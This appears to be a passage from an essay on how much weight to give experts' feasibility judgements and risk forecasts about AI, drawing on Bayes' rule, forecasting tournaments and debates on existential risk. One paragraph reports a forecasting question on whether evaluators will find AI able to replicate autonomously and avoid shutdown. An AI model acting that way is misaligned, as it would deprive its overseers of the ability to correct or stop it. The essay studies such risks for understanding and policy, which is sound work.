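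Another question from the 2022 tournament has a similar problem. Participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports answers of 1% from superforecasters and 9% from domain experts. Someone could expect such a system by 2030 and still give a low answer, because Bostrom might disagree or say nothing. The low forecasts could therefore turn out to be right for a reason unrelated to AI's abilities.

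The wording also matters in one of Clarke's favourite examples of failure. In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a rocket able to carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land precisely on a city was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a rocket that far in 1957. Twelve years is arguably "many years", so Bush's forecast was defensible. His advice, "I think we can leave that out of our thinking", was much worse, because a country that needs a decade to build such a rocket, or to prepare for an enemy's, has to think about it well before it exists.

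A claim's wording also determines whether an experiment tests it. RAND's study of attack plans cannot refute Amodei's forecast, because it used models from 2023 and he was predicting what later models would do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) adds that no team in the study had AI without the internet, so the study could measure only what AI added to a web search.

Ambiguity doesn't explain the other large errors, because each concerned an outcome that could be clearly checked: the price of hydrogen, the number of novices whose samples passed, or whether an AI system reached the gold-medal score.

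### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the flaws in people's intuitions, while Klein admired experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition is trustworthy if the expert works in a regular environment, with reliable signs of what will happen, and has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions, because burning buildings behave in broadly similar ways and the commander soon sees whether a decision worked.

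An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for these conditions. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate.

A question about whether something can be done for the first time meets neither condition. Nobody has seen it happen, so nobody could have learned which signs come before it. Feedback may take decades, and the expert may not live to get it. Rutherford died five years before the first reactor ran. Someone who says a thing can never be done may get no feedback at all.

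Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of a doctor who often sensed which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Warnings about AI can have the opposite effect and prevent the predicted harm. If a warning leads companies to add safeguards and no attack follows, the person who gave it cannot tell whether the safeguards worked or the danger was never there.

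The same person can be a real expert on one question and a poor judge of another, which Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise. They cite a review that lists astronomers and physicists among the professions with real skill. Clarke, who had friends among the astronomers, thought they had "an appalling record as prophets". Both can be right, because predicting an eclipse is a different task from predicting whether an aeroplane can be built. Fermi made both kinds of prediction. In December 1942, after watching the pile respond each time the control rod came out a little further, he correctly predicted what the next step would do. He had no such measurements when he gave his 10% estimate in 1939.

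In unpredictable settings, simple statistical rules often do better than people, mainly because they are consistent. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies. The rules were clearly more accurate than professionals in 63 of them and less accurate in 8. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament likewise failed to beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the trend. But a statistical rule needs many similar past cases and fairly stable conditions, and both are missing when the question is whether something can be done for the first time.

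### What a calculation can add

Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition. An expert can also work out an answer from known laws and measurements, which may hold in conditions nobody has yet seen. Frisch and Peierls did this for the atomic bomb and correctly concluded that it was possible, even though their figure for the critical mass was far too low.

A calculation can fail just as badly as an intuition if it starts from the wrong assumptions. Clarke gives an example from spaceflight. In 1926 A. W. Bickerton worked out that each gram leaving the Earth needs 15,180 calories. He noted that nitroglycerine holds less than 1,500 calories a gram, and concluded that a flight to the Moon was basically impossible. But the fuel does not have to leave the Earth. A rocket can burn many grams of fuel for every gram it sends to the Moon.

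In 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would need to weigh a million tons at take-off to bring one pound back from the Moon. Clarke puts the real figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he assumed a wasteful route and an acceleration so low that the rocket used most of its fuel working against gravity near the ground.

Campbell's assumptions made the flight harder than it had to be, so his result showed only that one bad plan would fail. To show that something is impossible, a calculation has to assume the most favourable conditions that anyone could arrange. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did this when they calculated whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure.

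This kind of calculation can answer some questions about AI, such as how much memory a copy of a very large model would need. But no known law predicts how next year's model will score on a test, or how likely a beginner is to notice a mistake in a chatbot's instructions. Active Site had to run an experiment to find out how much AI helped beginners in the laboratory, and according to METR it cost $1.9 million.

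## How much weight a feasibility judgement deserves

Experiments like Active Site's take months and cost a lot, so people usually have to decide how far to trust specialists before anyone has run one. The rule for this in probability theory is that the new odds equal the old odds times the Bayes factor.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1, and 20% means odds of 0.25. The Bayes factor for an expert verdict is the probability of hearing that verdict if the feat is feasible, divided by the probability of hearing it if the feat is infeasible.

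### What a panel's "no" is worth

Suppose a panel of specialists says that a feat is not feasible by 2030. A balanced panel says "not feasible" in 20% of the cases where the feat is feasible by the date, and in 80% of the cases where it is not, so the Bayes factor for feasibility is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Someone who gave the feat a 50% chance of being feasible by 2030 had odds of 1. Multiplying by 0.25 gives odds of 0.25, so they should now give it a 20% chance.

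A pessimistic panel says "not feasible" in 60% of the cases where the feat is feasible and in 90% of the cases where it is not. The Bayes factor for that verdict is 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, so the same person's probability should fall only to 40%. The table also includes someone who started at 10%, and the results if the panel says "feasible" instead.

| Chance before the verdict | Balanced panel says no | Pessimistic panel says no | Either panel says yes |
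|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| 10% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 31% |

Suppose one panel says "yes" to 80% of the things that are possible and 20% of those that are not, while a more pessimistic panel says "yes" to 40% and 10%. A "yes" from either panel has a Bayes factor of 4, since 0.8/0.2 and 0.4/0.1 are equal. The pessimists' "yes" is much stronger evidence than their "no", and Clarke's law is right about that difference. But Clarke also thought that a distinguished scientist's "impossible" was very probably wrong, whereas the pessimists' "no" is right 60% of the time if the starting chance is 50%.

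All these rates are illustrative, since few studies have scored denials and none measures such rates well. Someone who thinks they are equally likely to be hearing either kind of panel should average the two panels' rates. The averages are 40% and 85%, which lower a 50% belief to 32%.

A panel can correctly reject most infeasible proposals without being informative. One that rejects every proposal is right about all the infeasible ones, but its verdict has a Bayes factor of 1, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether a proposal is feasible.

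### Ten experts with one reason

If ten specialists each had the pessimistic panel's rates and judged independently, ten denials would have a combined Bayes factor of about 0.017, enough to lower a 50% belief that something is possible to below 2%. If nine of them had copied the tenth, the belief would fall only to 40%, the same as after one denial.

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001), a philosophical paper on how lay people can choose between specialists, explains when a second expert's agreement should count. Once one expert has endorsed a claim, a colleague's agreement adds evidence only if it was more probable with the claim true than with the claim false. If the colleague follows the first expert 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false, the Bayes factor from their agreement is 0.8/0.8, or 1. Goldman calls such a colleague a "non-discriminating reflector". The colleague need not be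 slavish, since the factor is also 1 if they follow the first expert only 40% of the time in both cases.

The colleague's agreement adds evidence only if the colleague had some chance of catching the first expert's mistake. The colleague might have separate evidence, such as another experiment, or might check the first expert's reasons for flaws that the first expert never considered and find none. The separate proof checkers that accepted the Riemann proof were independent in this way.

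The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we could treat experts as independent until we learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Suppose ten physicists in 1933 had all doubted nuclear power because proton beams waste energy. Their agreement would have been good evidence that proton beams waste energy, but almost no evidence about neutrons.

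Alarming claims should be judged the same way. If twenty biosecurity specialists are worried because they all heard one company's summary of its unpublished tests, an outsider has roughly one piece of evidence, not twenty. Counting experts can even favour the wrong side. Goldman says that even if creationists with scientific credentials outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a lay person should not side with the creationists, partly because they depend more on their leaders' opinions.

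### A verdict or an argument

When an expert says only that something can't be done, an outsider can judge the claim only by the expert's reputation. If the expert also explains why, the outsider can see which cases the claim covers. For example, anyone who heard Rutherford's reason for calling atomic power "moonshine" could have asked whether it applied to particles without a charge.

Other specialists can also check a stated mechanism or repeat a calculation. Bad arguments are less likely than good ones to survive these checks, so a denial whose argument has survived criticism deserves a Bayes factor further from 1 than a denial with no argument. This is a reason to prefer calculations that other people have checked, since an unchecked calculation can be wrong, as J. W. Campbell's figure of a million tons for a Moon rocket shows.

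Lay people often cannot judge the premises, but Goldman thinks they can still learn something by watching whether each side has an answer to the other. In the letters of 2003, a reader who knew no chemistry could see that Smalley stopped defending the need for fingers once Drexler brought up enzymes, and that Drexler had no experiment to set against the claim that few reactions would work reliably. Goldman warns against judging by how quick and smooth the answers are, because a trained debater can look better informed than a real expert.

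An expert's interests are often easier to find out about than their competence. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. If the drugs were equally good, a favourable conclusion from a company-funded study is weak evidence, since nearly all such studies reach one, but an unfavourable conclusion would be strong evidence.

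Goldman suggests that the best evidence of an expert's reliability may be a record of past success. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and check. Feasibility judgements with dates can be checked in the same way once the date arrives. But few specialists have made enough of them about similar feats for an outsider to work out how often each specialist is right.

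### Defer, discount or set aside

The simplest policy is to defer to specialists about their own subject. Cantrill defends this policy with the story of the radiologists, and Goldman offers some support for it. A car owner who doesn't know how to repair an engine can still see that a mechanic's repairs work, and can reasonably trust that mechanic about the next fault.

But few specialists have a record like the mechanic's for feats that nobody has yet achieved, and when the subject is AI, half of the question may lie outside their field. Defenders of deference can answer that nobody else has done clearly better. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters were about as accurate as specialists overall and less accurate on AI. The question can also be split between professions, with virologists judging which steps are hard and AI researchers judging what models may soon do. This answer is incomplete,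 though, because the virologists who forecast Active Site's trial were badly wrong about beginners doing virology.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) argues for discounting specialists' denials. He starts from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. A fire alarm gets people out because it makes leaving socially safe, and Yudkowsky thinks that no event will do this for human-level AI before it exists. When experts stay calm because their colleagues do, their judgements are also poor independent evidence.

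Yudkowsky mainly argues that "decades away" describes how a problem feels to someone who can't see how to solve it, and that this feeling is much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. One of his examples is Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he flew. If specialists were equally likely to say "decades" in both situations, the statement would have a Bayes factor of 1, meaning it would not be evidence for either. Yudkowsky adds that breakthroughs come from the people who know most, so an average specialist's failure to see a method is weak evidence that nobody has one. He also notes that better tools make problems easier. When he asked on Twitter how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week what the whole field could once barely do, the most common answer was five years.

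He also describes asking a panel of famous AI researchers to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. Most of them had agreed that human-level AI was very far off. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them. The other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. The best systems then scored 50% to 60%, and a few months later one reached about 70%, still below the panellist's figure.

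Yudkowsky cites a survey of 352 AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. When the survey asked about automating every occupation instead, the forecast was 121 years. Yudkowsky attributes the gap to pressure to sound respectable. Readers on LessWrong pointed out that the occupations version asked about several particular jobs first, which may have led people to give a later final date. On either explanation, changing how the question was asked moved the answer by 77 years, so a date from such a survey deserves little weight on its own.

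A reader's example of a twenty-sided die is the best objection to the historical part of the argument. Someone who rolls until a 1 comes up should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Similarly, if breakthroughs arrive at random, a perfectly calibrated specialist will still say "decades" shortly before one, so Wright's error does not show that he judged badly.

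Yudkowsky can reply that the die supports his practical point, since nobody who waits for a warning will get one. The die player also gives a nearly 10% chance to a 1 in the next two rolls. In the same way, someone who expects to wait fifty years for an invention, with the same small chance each year, should give it about a 10% chance of arriving in the next five. Expecting an invention in fifty years therefore doesn't justify ruling it out for the next five. This argument is a reason to be less confident in a distant date, but it isn't evidence that the date is near. It also does little to weaken a denial based on physical law, such as the rejection of perpetual motion.

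Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should set aside estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, whether high or low. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. Extinction through AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, so the estimates rest only on forecasters' judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction through AI by 2100 a chance of 12% or more, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

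Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions cannot settle who is right. If two forecasters knew the true probability of every event, but one never gave a forecast below 1%, that forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Yet they calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect the difference reliably with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with a score that penalizes confident errors more heavily.

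This argument applies to forecasts of extinction, not to most feasibility judgements. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the milestone is precisely defined and close to real work. They would presumably object less to a forecast of how many novices will finish a laboratory task than to one about a written test.

A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own view that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. They argue in their essay that a government has to justify limits on people's freedom, so the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. This only partly answers the objection, because someone can accept that principle of legitimate government without concluding that the risk is small.

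*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman 2024) defends using probabilities even for rare or unique events. Hickman, who worked at the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that numbers make people accountable, because others can see who is consistently right about AI progress. That works for milestones, but it helps with extinction only if the people who are right about milestones also judge extinction better. The 2022 tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether those people agree about extinction.

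### Accurate forecasters and long-run risk

Philip Tetlock, one of the tournament's organisers, had doubts about the method before the tournament began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

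The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far with their estimates of various long-run risks. Every correlation was close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of the danger, so neither alarmed nor relaxed people can claim that the better forecasters agree with them.

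Few of the questions resolved so far were a good test of skill at foreseeing breakthroughs, so the finding does not show that short-run skill is irrelevant. More questions will resolve in 2030.

The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much. In spring 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to identify what divides them, with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were domain experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read, debated and made forecasts over eight weeks. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this, and the concerned group 31.

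At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic gave 0.10%. Eight weeks later the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Little of even that small change came from the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI after GPT-4 came out.

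The groups disagreed about what would follow from powerful AI. Neither misunderstanding nor disagreement about feasibility explains the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well, and both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years that included extinction and a severe fall in human well-being.

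The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as replicating autonomously and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer should narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. The replication experiments of 2026 are relevant to part of this question, but nobody in them seriously tried to track down the copies.

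Bayes' rule shows why evidence may fail to bring such people closer to agreement. Suppose both sides see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 25% should raise it to 77%, but someone who put it at 0.1% should raise it only to 1%. The gap between them has tripled, even though they treated the evidence identically. The starting points in this study came from general views of the world. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

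Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The institute thinks the most likely reason is that when people whose reasoning you trust change their minds, it suggests surprising new information. But if the peers are also watching each other, Goldman's warning about reflectors applies. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents the study in a scientific journal.

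### When the argument itself may be wrong

Participants concerned about AI risk gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps than the sceptics, who distrusted them. Long arguments for safety have the same weakness. No calculation can fully include the chance that it is mistaken, including the wartime calculation of whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show that this chance matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

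P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if it is flawed. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million (a thousandth of a thousandth) to the risk, which is almost all of the total and a thousand times the figure in the report.

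A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinised as closely as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of cases, although they know lives depend on it.

Their main example is the safety of particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven in New York might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One analysis used about thirty steps to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

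The argument did have a flaw, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be alive to notice if they had, so our survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, lower than the original, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't necessarily hide a danger.

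The weakest part of the method is its estimate of the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea what number to use. If it were one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, the possibility of a mistake would add almost nothing to the estimated risk in the example above. Anyone using the formula has to supply this number and defend it.

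Independent arguments reduce the problem, just as independent experts do. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any tiny black holes it made should evaporate. If they did not, they should keep their electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If that argument also failed, black holes dangerous to the Earth would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The machine would be dangerous only if all these arguments were wrong. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure can describe the risk if the physics is right, but nobody can be that sure of the physics.

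For AI, the argument counts against Jensen Huang's risk estimate of 0%. If the reasoning behind his estimate has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is 0.1%. The same argument lowers estimates close to 100% and hardly changes an estimate of 10%.

### Belief and precaution

People can think that something probably won't happen and still pay to guard against it, as they do when they insure a house. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 50% chance that AI will soon enable novices to start an epidemic, and a 20% chance that one of them will start one if they can. The chance of an epidemic is then 10%. If the epidemic would cost $1 trillion, a precaution that cuts the risk to 5% reduces the expected loss by $50 billion. The precaution is worth buying at $10 billion, even though there is a 90% chance that no epidemic would have happened without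 it.

Suppose the balanced panel says that novices won't be able to do it. The chance that they will be able to falls from 50% to 20%, and the chance of an epidemic falls from 10% to 4%. The precaution still prevents an expected loss of $20 billion, so the buyer should still buy it, even though the panel has rightly changed the buyer's belief. If the buyer had started with a 10% chance that novices would be able to do it, the chance of an epidemic before the panel answered would have been 2%, just enough for the precaution to pay for itself. The panel's "no" would then cut the expected saving to about $2.7 billion, which is less than the precaution costs, so the buyer should not buy it.

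Whether a precaution is worth taking depends on how much it would reduce the risk, which can't be worked out from the probability of disaster alone. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noted that forecasters rarely say whether their figure assumes that people will take precautions. If it does, the figure may be low only because the forecaster expects people to act, so it would be a mistake to quote it as a reason to do nothing.

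Expected-loss reasoning goes wrong when the imagined loss has no limit. By this reasoning, someone who values humanity's whole future at a million trillion dollars should pay up to $10 billion to remove a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of losing it. People can imagine hundreds of dangers that unlikely, and no budget could cover them all. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a minute chance of eternal reward is enough reason to believe in God. They also worry about larger probabilities, since even a 1% chance of billions of deaths could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

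Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their argument would forbid someone to drop a pencil because nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for the pencil but not for AI, because both action and inaction on AI could plausibly do harm. A pause in development might prevent a disaster, or it might delay a medicine or give a less careful developer the lead. Those losses also belong in the calculation, and they depend on feasibility judgements that are no more certain than the ones about the danger.

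Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways wanted such policies to also help if the risk is high. Several sceptics in the adversarial collaboration would probably agree, since they considered their own low estimates worryingly high. One thought a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

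The disagreement about risk matters more for expensive measures. A precaution that is worth taking at a risk of 0.05% is justified on both the sceptics' median estimate of 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. One that is worth taking only above 5% is justified only on the concerned group's estimate, so the two groups would have to resolve their disagreement about the risk.
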